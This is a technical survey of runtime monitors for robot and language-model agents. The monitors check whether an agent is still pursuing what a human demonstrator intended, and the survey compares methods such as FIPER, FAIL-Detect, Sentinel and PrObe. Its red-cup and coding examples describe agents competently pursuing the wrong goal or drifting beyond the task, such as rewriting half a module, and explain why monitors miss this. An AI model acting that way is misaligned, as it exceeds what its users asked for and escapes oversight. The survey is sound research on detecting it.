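# Detecting when an agent has stopped following a demonstrator's intent

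## Demonstrations, intent and the ways an agent can depart from it

Many robots and software agents learn tasks from people, who demonstrate them or describe them in words. Neither a demonstration nor an instruction contains everything the person meant, so an agent can act competently on an interpretation the person never intended. Researchers in both robotics and AI safety try to detect this while the agent is still acting. The usual tool is a runtime monitor, which scores the agent's behaviour as it unfolds and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The monitor has to check the behaviour against the demonstrator's intent, meaning the goal and constraints the person meant to convey rather than the exact motions or words they used.

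### How agents learn from people

Imitation learning trains an agent to reproduce recorded behaviour. In robotics a person typically steers an arm through the task while the system stores camera images, joint positions and motor commands. The simplest form is behaviour cloning. A neural network called the policy takes in what the robot has observed so far (h) and a description of the task (g), and assigns a probability to each possible action a. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise

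L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(a | h, g) ]

averaged over the demonstrated moments. In other words, training makes the demonstrator's action as probable as possible in the situation where the demonstrator took it. Nothing in the formula refers to why the demonstrator took it.

The best-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that small errors compound, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues explain in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. Demonstrations cover only the situations demonstrators encountered. A robot that grips a cup slightly off-centre may see an image that no demonstration contains, and its next action may be worse as a result. Low error on the recorded actions therefore does not guarantee that the robot will finish the task.

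Some policies also take demonstrations as an input while they run. *AED* (Yeh, Hung and colleagues, 2024), a paper on detecting errors in such policies, writes one as π(a | s, D), where the action a depends on the current state s and a few demonstrations D. With such a policy, the owner of a household robot could show it a task in a new kitchen without retraining it.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives its task in words. It starts as a network that has learned from web data to relate images to text, and is then trained by imitation learning on robot demonstrations to output movements, often in short sequences called action chunks. One widely tested VLA is π0.5, from Physical Intelligence. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in real homes, plus a much larger mixture from other robots and the web, and had it clean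 kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. At each step, the model first outputs a subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then the motion for it.

Researchers often test VLAs in simulation on *LIBERO* (2023), whose task suites are called Spatial, Object, Goal and 100. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal use the same objects in the same places and differ only in what the robot must do with them, so the robot cannot infer its task from the scene alone.

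Language-model agents work on computers, where a program runs the model in a loop. At each step, the model reads the instruction and a record of everything so far, then writes a command, such as one to edit a file or open a web page. The program executes the command and adds the result to the record. The person usually conveys their intent in a paragraph of text, sometimes with a worked example or two.

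### The red cup

Suppose a person shows a robot, three times, how to put a red cup on a shelf. A blue cup and some plates also stand on the table. The robot then does one of the following:

- (a) it picks up the red cup and drops it on the way;
- (b) it picks up the blue cup and sets it neatly on the shelf;
- (c) it shelves the red cup and then goes on to clear the whole table.

Case (a) is an execution failure, in which the agent pursues the intended goal but does not achieve it. Case (b) is wrong-goal behaviour, in which the agent competently pursues a different goal. Case (c) is goal drift, an unauthorised change during the run in the goal that the agent's actions serve. For example, a coding agent told to repair one failing test may write a patch that does not work (a), repair a different test (b), or repair the right one and then rewrite half the module (c).

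Robot researchers know execution failures best. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sorts failed runs into types such as getting stuck, displacing the object and failing to grasp it. Failed grasps made up 56.7% of the failures of GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia, on a real robot. Success rates alone don't distinguish such failures from wrong choices of object. *APT* (2026), which proposes a way of training VLAs, scores whether the robot followed the instruction separately from whether the physical action succeeded. On the test suite with the largest gap, the APT policy followed the instruction 82% of the time, compared with 62% for π0.5.

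*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) draws the division between what a robot could do and what a stakeholder thinks it should do. One of its examples is hard to place in either category. A robot told to pick up a bag of chips lifts the right bag, but its grip crushes the chips, which breaks a constraint that nobody thought to state. If the intent includes unbroken chips, this is an execution failure, though a checker that tests only the bag's final position would count it as a success.

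Cases (b) and (c) are hard to detect because they can look much like successful runs. Many monitors flag camera images unlike those of successful runs, or actions that are uncertain or inconsistent from one moment to the next. A dropped cup tends to produce both. In case (b), the camera shows a gripper closing on a cup and carrying it to a shelf, much as in the demonstrations, and the motion is smooth because the policy is carrying out a well-practised movement. The cup is the wrong colour, but a monitor that does not flag a new tablecloth or a change of light may not flag that either. In case (c), every grasp can resemble something in the training data, and the first part of the run is exactly what the person wanted.

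The datasets in *I-FailSense* (2025) isolate this difficulty by pairing a recording of an expert completing one task with an instruction for another task of the same type. For example, footage of a robot lifting the red block might come with the instruction "lift the blue block". The expert's motion is wrong only because it doesn't match the instruction. Execution failures can also be hard to notice. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a detector for unusual internal features with one for disagreement between successive action chunks. On a real robot, both detectors missed some failures, or caught them late, because features and actions stayed consistent for too long.

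### What three demonstrations leave open

Suppose the red cup stood on the left in all three demonstrations. The person meant "this cup", but the recordings also fit "whatever stands on the left" and, less well, "any cup". A robot that picked either cup at random would have chosen the red one all three times with probability 1/8, so further repetitions soon make "any cup" implausible. Repetitions with the cups in the same places cannot distinguish "this cup" from "whatever stands on the left", because both goals predict the same recordings. Only a demonstration with the cups moved would distinguish them. Case (c) is similarly uncertain, because a recording has to end somewhere, and its ending after one cup does not prove that the person wanted the rest of the table left alone.

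In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The paper describes each preference by five features, including the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the mug. For each feature, the person may want more, want less or not care. This gives 242 distinct preferences, excluding the case of not caring about any feature, and a single path of the arm can fit many of them. Verbal instructions narrow the choice but can also be incomplete. For example, "stay away" doesn't specify what to stay away from.

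VLAs do confuse the object with its place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in five LIBERO-Object tasks and kept the instruction unchanged. Five of the six VLAs tested closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training, on whatever was there now. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. VLAs can also fail when the instruction changes instead of the scene. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues found that π0.5, on a real robot, picked up the object from the original instruction in 74.2% of trials and the newly requested one in 5.8%.

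A monitor that receives only the demonstrations inherits their ambiguity. It cannot fault the blue cup unless something tells it that the colour mattered.

### What a monitor computes

At time t the monitor has the history hₜ, meaning all observations and actions up to t, and some statement g of what the person wanted, which may be an instruction, a set of demonstrations or merely a collection of successful runs. From these it computes a score sₜ = s(hₜ, g), higher when the run looks worse. Given a threshold λ, the alarm time is the first crossing:

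T = min { t : sₜ > λ }

If the score never crosses the threshold, the monitor raises no alarm. Implementations refine this rule slightly. For example, the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) waits until the score has stayed above the threshold for three frames, so that one noisy frame does not stop the robot.

The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable runs on which the monitor raises an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of bad runs on which it raises none. Both can also be computed per action, but per-action rates can differ greatly from per-run rates. For example, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of actions, independently of one another, will interrupt about 95% of acceptable runs that last 300 actions.

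Raising the threshold λ reduces false alarms but increases misses. AUROC summarises a monitor's performance without fixing λ. It is the probability that a random bad run scores above a random good one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless if λ is badly chosen.

Detection delay is the time from the onset of the departure to the alarm. Measuring it requires a definition of onset, and definitions made for task failure suit some of the cup cases better than others. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* places the onset at the last time the robot drops the object or at the step by which a fixed share of successful runs had reached the stage that the failed run never reaches, whichever is earlier. This definition works for the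 dropped cup. For the blue cup, it would place the onset at about the time when the red cup should have been in the gripper, although the arm may have started moving in the wrong direction well before then. It gives no onset for the cleared table, because that run reached its last stage and counts as a success.

A short detection delay is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) points out that, with no limit on false alarms, the best rule is to raise the alarm on the first frame. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a noisy signal shifts slightly at sample 500. With a threshold of 2, the detector reacts 60 samples after the shift. A threshold of 1 would catch the change much sooner, but also sets off a false alarm at sample 112.

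Accuracy scores that ignore timing are also misleading. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared robot monitors with a clock that uses no sensor data and raises an alarm after a set number of steps. One of the monitors was FIPER, introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025). On the PushT task, the clock reached a balanced accuracy of .971, against .712 for FIPER. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Every failed test run continued to the 38-step limit, while successful runs stopped on success, so a late alarm picked out the failures almost perfectly. When the score also rewarded early alarms, the clock fell to .525 and FIPER scored .554.

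### Task failure and departure from intent

Most robot monitors predict whether the robot will complete its task. Römer and colleagues use successful runs to set FIPER's thresholds and define its output as a forecast of whether a run will succeed or fail. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, likewise counts an alarm as correct if it comes at any step of a run in which the policy fails.

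By that standard, the dropped cup is a positive case and the cleared table is a negative one. Many test runs could not contain case (c) because they end as soon as the task succeeds. The blue cup counts as a failure if the checker tests for the right cup, but ordinary test data may hold few such runs or none. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) ran the open model OpenVLA 352 times on LIBERO-Goal with plain instructions. It failed 79 times, each time by stalling without completing any task. A monitor could score perfectly on those runs without being tested on a competent robot with the wrong goal. Srivastava and Aqlan then produced such cases by forbidding a task in the instruction. A monitor based on the policy's uncertainty about its actions flagged only 21% of the runs in which the robot carried out the forbidden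 task anyway.

Researchers have tried several ways to estimate whether an agent is following the demonstrator's intent. Some methods compare a run with successful ones, on the assumption that runs that go wrong look unusual. Others examine the policy's internal features, either by comparing them with features of the demonstrations or by using a linear probe, a linear function fitted to predict one quantity, such as the goal, from the network's activations. Goal inference uses the agent's actions to estimate which goal it is pursuing and raises an alarm if that goal is not the intended one. An external judge is a separate model that reads or watches the run and rates it against the stated task. The remaining option is to ask a person, and in a robot-gated system the robot decides when to ask.

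These approaches differ on three questions. The first is whether a robot that skilfully shelves the blue cup leaves any trace in its motion or activations that a monitor could find. The second is whether a monitor can judge each action on its own. In case (c), lifting a plate looks innocent unless one knows that the red cup is already on the shelf and that nobody asked for more. The third is whether the person who reviews the result will notice the error, since they may see a neatly shelved blue cup and approve it.

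## Comparing behaviour with successful runs

The monitors in this group learn what a successful run looks like and raise an alarm when a new run departs from it. Developers can train them without examples of failure.

That is a large practical advantage, because imitation learning already starts from recordings of people succeeding. Failures have to be produced and labelled, and Römer and colleagues point out that producing them can endanger the robot and its surroundings. Failures also vary. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, show a single policy failing in six ways to put a square nut on a peg. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, settled on the peg at one of three wrong angles, or never left the table. A classifier trained on slips may not recognise a tilted nut, whereas a model of success doesn't need a list of everything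 that can go wrong. Several of the monitors below also need only 10 to 50 successful runs to set their alarm thresholds.

Those runs should come from the policy rather than the demonstrator. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) got many more false alarms when they set thresholds from the demonstrations, because even a successful policy passes through states slightly unlike those the demonstrator visited. They also removed successful runs with unacceptable behaviour, such as jitter. If a run that closed a box but damaged its lids stayed in the set, the monitor could treat damaged lids as normal. The demonstrator's intent therefore enters such a monitor mainly through the choice of runs.

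### Setting the threshold

Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold λ from n held-out successful runs and a target false-alarm rate α. Some robots also use it to help decide when to ask a person.

Start by reducing each run to one number, its highest score at any moment:

Sᵢ = max over t of sₜ in run i

The monitor raises an alarm somewhere in run i exactly when Sᵢ > λ. Now sort the n peaks from smallest to largest and choose

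k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, λ = the k-th smallest peak

where the brackets mean rounding up.

To see why this works, consider a new successful run with peak Sₙ₊₁. Assume that the n + 1 peaks are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new peak then has the same chance, 1/(n + 1), of taking each rank from lowest to highest. It stays at or below λ exactly when its rank is k or lower, so

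P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ λ) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

and the probability of a false alarm is at most α. Ties can only reduce it. The argument doesn't depend on what the score measures or how it is distributed.

With n = 39 and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 40 × 0.95 = 38, so the threshold is the 38th smallest peak, which is the second largest. A new successful run sets off an alarm only if its peak ranks 39th or 40th smallest out of 40, which has probability 2/40, or 5%.

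A small calibration set limits how low a false-alarm rate the method can guarantee. With 19 runs, the threshold for α = 0.05 is the largest peak. With 10 runs, k would be 11, but there are only 10 peaks, so the method can't guarantee a 5% rate. The lowest it can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may do worse. If runs are independent, a calibration set of 39 runs has about a 9% chance of producing a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

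Exchangeability fails when new runs come from different conditions, for example because someone has moved the camera, changed the lighting or retrained the policy. It also fails if the developers fit the score to the same runs they use for calibration, since those runs will then look more familiar than new ones. The derivation uses one number per run because neighbouring frames resemble each other, so 1,000 frames from one run are not 1,000 independent examples.

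Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only successful runs. It doesn't limit missed failures or ensure that most alarms are genuine. Xu and colleagues tested one policy that successfully moved a can into a bin in 98% of runs. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor that caught every failure of such a policy would still raise about 4.9 false alarms and 2 real ones per 100 runs.

### Consistency of successive plans

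Agia and colleagues built a monitor called Sentinel for diffusion policies, which start from random noise and gradually remove it to produce a chunk of actions. On PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, the policy plans 16 steps, carries out the first 8 and plans again. The last 8 steps of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one, so the two should agree there if the scene develops as expected.

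Individual plans can differ harmlessly, however. A policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may sample "left" once and "right" the next time. Sentinel's action-consistency score, STAC, therefore samples many plans at each step, 256 on PushT, and compares the two distributions. One of the distances it can use is the maximum mean discrepancy. If X and X′ are samples from the old plans and Y and Y′ from the new ones, restricted to the moments they share, then

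D = E[κ(X, X′)] + E[κ(Y, Y′)] − 2E[κ(X, Y)], κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β)

The function κ is close to 1 for similar plans and close to 0 for very different ones, and β sets the scale. When the old and new samples come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel. D grows as the new plans move away from the old. STAC adds up D over the run. This sum never falls, so its final value is also its maximum, and conformal calibration applies directly.

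A policy can also act consistently while stalling or putting an object in the wrong place. For these cases, Sentinel adds a vision-language model, which receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. A prompt tells the model to write questions about the video, answer them and then judge whether the robot will fail. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, so Sentinel queried it only twice per run and relied on STAC for urgent problems. An alarm from either component stops the robot.

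Agia and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of four tasks: PushT, closing a box with three lids, covering an object with a cloth, and pushing a chair under a table with a real robot. They then changed the objects' sizes or positions beyond what the demonstrations contained. The baselines measured the variance of the policy's actions, the error in reconstructing those actions from noise, or the distance between current observations and those in successful runs.

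On the box task, STAC caught 99% of failures with 6% false alarms. The policy closed 41% of the boxes of unfamiliar size, but all three baselines that measured the distance between observations raised an alarm in every one of those successful runs. On the chair task, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes. One false alarm is unsurprising because the threshold was set from 10 runs, too few to guarantee a 5% false alarm rate.

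The cloth task was harder for STAC, which caught only 12% of failures. The policy usually failed by smoothly releasing the cloth before reaching the object. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, raised detection to 88%, with 11% false alarms. Nearly all the detection of these smooth failures therefore came from the language model, which had the task description.

Römer and colleagues found that cumulative scores such as STAC's running total also detect failed runs late, and that they detect them mostly because those runs last longer than successful ones. The clock that Li and colleagues tested on PushT relied on the same difference in length. Xu and colleagues likewise found that STAC usually raised its alarm only after a typical successful run would have ended.

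### Density of observations

FAIL-Detect, the method of Xu and colleagues, can score what the robot observes instead of what it plans. Xu and colleagues tried several scores and got the most consistent results from one they call logpZO. It works as follows:

1. A network learns from successful demonstrations to transform observations, made up of image features and the robot's own state, step by step into standard Gaussian noise.
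2. At run time, the network applies the same transformation to the current observation and produces a vector Z.
3. The score is ‖Z‖². The Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−‖Z‖²/2), so a high score means that the observation is improbable given the demonstrations.

One could instead compute the density of the observation itself, but this requires an extra integral that is hard to estimate when observations have thousands of dimensions.

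A constant threshold suits such a score poorly, because some stages of a task vary more than others even when all goes well. FAIL-Detect therefore calculates a band that changes over time. It splits the successful runs into two groups. From group A it computes the average score μₜ at each time and a scale wₜ for how much room to allow there. For each run j in group B, it then finds the largest scaled excess over the average:

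Rⱼ = max over t of (sₜ − μₜ)/wₜ

The threshold at time t is λₜ = μₜ + h·wₜ, where h is the (1 − α) quantile of these numbers. Each run in group B again contributes a single number, so the ranking argument still applies, with n now the size of group B.

The tests used diffusion policies and flow-matching policies, which are closely related. They covered four simulated tasks, including the nut, the can and passing a hammer between two arms, and two tasks for a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The main baselines were STAC, without Sentinel's language model, and a method that measures the distance from the current observation to clusters of training observations. With the best of FAIL-Detect's scores chosen in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A user has to choose one score in advance, so should expect somewhat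 lower accuracy. The new score was much faster than STAC, taking 0.04 seconds per step on the nut task against STAC's 1.45.

In simulation, a band based on ordinary runs still worked after Xu and colleagues raised a camera by 10 cm partway through. On the real robot, they crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or provided a green towel for the spill when the training data had only white and grey ones. Bands from the original setting then performed worse for most scores, and some flagged every run, although the policies still completed the task in roughly half of them. Xu and colleagues respond that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures, which is fair if the person cares about smoothness. But someone who wanted the spill wiped up would probably not mind a green towel, and an unfamiliarity score doesn't show how much of it is due to the towel's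 colour and how much to the robot's clumsiness.

### Requiring two signals

To avoid such false alarms, FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when its score for unfamiliar observations and its score for uncertain actions are above their thresholds at the same time.

The observation score uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second is trained to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from successful runs. Because it is trained only on those observations, the gap between the two outputs tends to grow when the robot encounters something new.

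For the action score, FIPER samples a batch of action chunks and divides the space of possible gripper positions into cells. At each future step it computes the entropy

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of samples in cell c, and then adds up H over the chunk. Entropy treats a choice between clear options differently from general confusion. Suppose half the samples go to a cell on the left of an obstacle and half to a cell on the right. The variance is large, but the entropy is only 1 bit. Samples spread evenly over 16 cells have an entropy of 4 bits, even if all the cells are close together. FIPER sums both scores over a sliding window of recent steps, so a brief spike is less likely to stop the robot.

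Requiring both signals cannot produce more false alarms than using either alone, so the conformal guarantee still holds, but the detector misses a failure if either score stays low.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on sorting and stacking blocks, PushT, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair, with a separate policy for each task. FIPER's average balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO and 0.68 for STAC, two of the baselines. In its main configuration, which uses a time-varying threshold that the conformal guarantee does not cover, FIPER caught 92% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. With a band that the guarantee does cover, it caught 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs, for the same balanced accuracy. Most test runs involved altered objects or starting positions, where exchangeability fails, so a false-alarm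 rate above the target doesn't contradict the guarantee.

The comparison supports the two-signal rule. With the same band, an alarm from either score alone would have caught 98% of failures but interrupted 82% of successful runs. The margin over the baselines warrants caution because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its performance on the evaluation tasks, and they fitted the observation score to the same successful runs that set its threshold.

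### Newer monitors

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) also measures the consistency of plans, but its score takes much less computation. Its main policy, a transformer that outputs action chunks, produces one plan per observation, so there is no distribution to sample. The score is the mean squared difference between the new plan and the previous one over the time steps they share. On six tasks with a real two-armed robot, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.78 for a version of FAIL-Detect. It was weakest on folding a towel, where it caught half of the failures; plans for handling cloth change a good deal even when the task is going well.

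Zheng and colleagues set the threshold from individual frames pooled across 10 successful runs, with α = 0.001, so the guarantee for whole runs derived above does not apply. At α = 0.05, balanced accuracy fell to 0.51, which is close to chance. This is unsurprising because a 20-second run at 30 frames per second has 600 frames, and about 30 of them would be flagged even if the run were successful.

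Rewind-IL also acts on its alarms. Before deployment, a vision-language model picks out safe intermediate moments in the demonstration videos, such as just after a grasp. After an alarm, the robot returns to the last such moment it passed, discards its old plan and tries again. This raised average task success from 66.7% to 80.0%. When an operator deliberately disturbed every run, success rose from 18.3% to 76.7%. Under disturbance, success was still 67.5% with FAIL-Detect as the detector, but it was 20.8% when the robot returned only to the point where the alarm signal cleared. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing a good place to restart.

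Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, extend the density approach from single observations to short sequences. Their detector learns which image features should follow from the last four frames and the next four commanded actions. It then scores the frame that arrives, using the same transformation into noise as logpZO. This helps when a camera freezes, because each repeated frame looks normal but does not fit the robot's commands. With the wrist camera, the new detector caught 9 of 10 such failures and logpZO caught 1.

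Huang and colleagues tested two tasks in simulation, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and two on a real surgical robot, retracting synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt. They calibrated on 19 successful runs per task with α = 0.05, so each threshold was the largest of 19 peaks. The wrist-camera detector caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs of 20 types and raised false alarms in 2.5% of 80 successful runs. LogpZO caught 61.9% at the same false-alarm rate. Detection came an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began.

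These results depend heavily on the camera. With a fixed camera, the same method caught only 46.2% of failures. The results may also slightly overstate the detector's performance, because Huang and colleagues induced 230 of the failures themselves, for example by forcing the gripper open or shifting the arm. The wrist-camera detector caught 98.7% of those, compared with 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally.

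### Familiar behaviour with the wrong goal

The main objection to all these monitors is that they detect novelty rather than error. They can flag a harmless green towel because it is new, and they can miss the agent wrongly shelving the blue cup if that action is well practised.

FIPER's two-signal rule handles the green towel reasonably well, because it raises no alarm when the scene is unfamiliar but the policy's plan is still clear. The rule does not help with the blue cup and may make matters worse. If the policy was trained with both cups, the scene is familiar and the plan is clear, so both scores stay low. Even if the policy's plans were split between the cups, the entropy score might stay low, because Römer and colleagues designed it to tolerate a choice between a few distinct options, such as which object to pick up first. That tolerance is sensible when any of the objects will do,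 but here the error is choosing the wrong cup.

The other scores have similar gaps. A robot that reaches steadily for the blue cup has consistent plans, so a consistency score wouldn't flag it. The surgical detector checks only whether the images follow from the commanded actions, and a command to grasp the blue cup does lead to an image of a grasped blue cup. Huang and colleagues aim their detector at low-level execution failures and suggest combining it with separate checks on the procedure. Rewinding wouldn't help either, since a policy that has mistaken the goal is likely to pick the same cup again.

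For a robot that does one job in one place, these methods may work if the successful runs all come from that job. If every calibration run shelves the red cup, a blue cup in the gripper is a departure from normal. But the score must respond to colour, and Xu and colleagues report that their learned scores sometimes rely on simple facts, such as whether the gripper is open, and make less use of the images. Such a score could miss the change of cup, because the gripper closes the same way on both. A monitor that did respond to colour might flag the green towel again.

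The reply is also hard to apply to a robot that receives a new task from three demonstrations. Even if those demonstrations could be used in place of successful runs of the policy, three are too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/4.

Of the tests above, FIPER's sorting task is the closest to the blue cup case, because each block belongs in a box of matching colour. FIPER's balanced accuracy there was 0.66, its lowest across the five tasks. But failures also include blocks that fall off the table, so the figure doesn't separately measure how well FIPER detects competent sorting into the wrong box.

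## Comparing the policy's features with the demonstrations

When a gripper is above a blue cup, the policy's internal features might show which cup the person asked for, because the network computes them from the task as well as the image. The camera image alone doesn't show this. A monitor that reads the features could therefore detect an error before it is visible on camera. This adds little computation, since the policy has to compute the features anyway.

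The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* tracks features that match recognisable concepts. In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the feature for a closing gripper switched on early, and the features for "gripper near the bowl" and "bowl grasped" never switched on.

Most of the detectors below learn from failed runs as well as successful ones, so the choice of failures affects what they can recognise.

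### Adaptable error detection

Yeh and colleagues wanted a system that notifies operators when a policy is "inconsistent with the intent of demonstrations". Their policies receive a few demonstrations at run time, so one policy can put a mug into whichever bowl the demonstrator used. In the experiments, they used a success condition for each task as a proxy for the intent. In the drawer task, for example, the robot must fully close the drawer that the demonstrator closed and leave the other one alone.

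The problem has three difficulties:

- The detector has to work in new environments. The background and the objects differ from those in its training data, so even correct behaviour looks unfamiliar.
- Often nothing visible marks the start of an error. In surveillance footage, an anomaly might be a cyclist who suddenly appears on the pavement. A robot that starts moving towards the wrong bowl looks much as it did a frame earlier. Yeh and colleagues distinguish small visual differences from misunderstandings of the task, and both are hard to see in adjacent frames.
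- The detector has to decide during the run, without knowing how it will end.

Their protocol follows a company that sells household robots:

1. The company trains the policy in environments it controls, using successful robot runs and a few demonstrations for each environment.
2. It freezes the policy and trains the detector on successful runs, failed runs and demonstrations from the same environments.
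3. In a customer's home, the policy and the detector receive a few demonstrations from the customer. Neither gets any practice runs there.

Yeh and colleagues produced the failed runs by letting an optimal policy carry out the task and interfering at a critical moment, such as the grasp. They knew when they had interfered, so they could label every frame as normal or as an error.

These training runs all come from an optimal policy. The policy for sale moves slightly differently, and a detector could mistake that difference for an error. Yeh and colleagues therefore randomly kept (probability 0.3), dropped (0.3), swapped (0.2) or copied (0.2) each frame in the recordings, which made the runs look faster, slower or jerkier. This helped the detectors that use the order of frames, especially when the policy was good and false alarms were the main risk.

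### How PrObe works

Yeh and colleagues call their detector PrObe, short for Pattern Observer. It has no image encoder of its own and takes its input from the frozen policy. For each frame, it does the following:

1. It divides the policy's feature vector f by its length, giving u = f/‖f‖. This is meant to reduce the effect of a new visual setting.
2. It turns u into a pattern p = IN[sign(u) ⊙ σ(Wu + b)]. The sign keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The term σ(Wu + b) is a learned gate, which gives each entry an importance between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and IN is a normalisation that rescales the result.
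3. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, reads the patterns in order. Its output, the pattern flow, summarises how they have changed during the run.
4. The policy has already condensed the demonstrations into a vector called the task embedding. PrObe transforms this vector, joins it to the pattern flow and predicts the probability that the current frame is an error.

PrObe brings in the demonstrations in the last step. In principle, this lets it accept a movement towards the left bowl after one set of demonstrations and reject the same movement after another.

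Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The first is the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and the frame labels. The second is the average absolute value of the pattern entries, which pushes most of them towards zero so that changes in the rest stand out.

The third loss separates normal frames from error frames while allowing for time. It takes an anchor frame a, a positive frame p with the same label and a negative frame n with the opposite label. With each letter standing for the frame's vector just before the final prediction, the loss is

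max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + mₜ, 0), where mₜ = m[1 − α(d_ap − d_an)]

Here d_ap and d_an are the capped distances in time from the anchor to the positive and negative frames. The loss is zero when the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin mₜ.

An ordinary triplet loss uses a fixed margin m, so it requires as much separation between two nearly identical frames on either side of an error's onset as between frames far apart. The time-aware version requires less separation between the nearly identical frames. With m = 1 and α = 0.1, for example, the margin is 1.5 if the positive is 2 frames from the anchor and the negative is 7 frames away, and 0.5 if those distances are swapped.

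### How well PrObe detects errors

Yeh and colleagues built seven simulated tasks with 322 training environments and 153 new ones. The tasks have between one and four stages:

- closing a drawer
- pressing a button
- putting a mug into a bowl
- moving a glass of water to a coaster
- pushing an object under a shelf
- boxing a small object and pushing the box under a shelf
- packing a product in a factory

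Three policies that summarise the demonstrations differently each attempted every new environment 20 times. Their success rates ranged from 9% to 91%, depending on the task. The failures in this test therefore came from the policies themselves, unlike the failures in the training data.

The four baselines learned their own image encoders. The first measured the distance between the current frame and the average demonstration frame, and learned only from successful runs. The second compared the current frame with the first and last frames of the demonstrations. The third was an LSTM that was given the run so far but not the demonstrations, and the fourth was a transformer that was given both.

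Besides AUROC, Yeh and colleagues report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad, and recall is the share of bad runs that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores roughly the share of bad runs in the test, so AUPRC values from different tasks are not directly comparable. For example, one policy in the boxing task failed 91% of the time, and the detector trained only on successes had an AUPRC of 0.94 even though its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

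PrObe ranked first by AUROC in 15 of the 21 combinations of task and policy, and by AUPRC in 17. Its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.82 on the mug task but only between 0.66 and 0.68 when the robot had to push an object under a shelf. The baseline trained only on successes had the worst average rank by AUROC, which would be expected if everything in a new home looks unfamiliar.

The result supports using the policy's features, but it doesn't isolate their contribution, because PrObe also differs from the baselines in its architecture, losses and size. It has 0.65 million parameters of its own, compared with 11 to 14 million for each baseline.

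These scores count an alarm anywhere in a failed run as correct. To check the timing, Yeh and colleagues annotated some runs of the mug task and plotted the detectors' outputs. In the failed run they show, PrObe's error probability rose less than five frames after the error, while the other detectors reacted too early or too late. Even a delay that short can matter. In another run, the simulation stopped six frames after the mug fell off the table, when PrObe's output was only beginning to rise. PrObe also did worse when the robot left the drawer slightly open, because the pattern flow hardly changed.

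A small trial on the button task tested whether the alarms were useful. After each alarm, the robot moved to a safe position above the table and tried again. With PrObe, the success rate rose from 80.6% to 82.2%, or six more successes per 360 runs. With the transformer baseline, the success rate fell to 71.7%, apparently because badly timed alarms interrupted attempts that would have succeeded.

In another test, every demonstrator missed the button and then pressed it on the second try. They presumably didn't intend to miss, so a detector that treated the exact motion as the goal might have raised more false alarms. PrObe's AUPRC rose slightly with all three policies. This is mildly encouraging, but the policies also failed a little more often, which by itself tends to raise AUPRC.

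All of these experiments were run in simulation, and the main comparison ran the detectors on recordings. The method also requires frame-by-frame error labels and an optimal policy to interfere with. A company may have both in its own test kitchens, but someone who wants to monitor an existing robot usually won't.

### One failure score for many tasks

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that monitors VLAs and needs only one label per run, success or failure. The same detector covers many tasks, including some absent from its training data.

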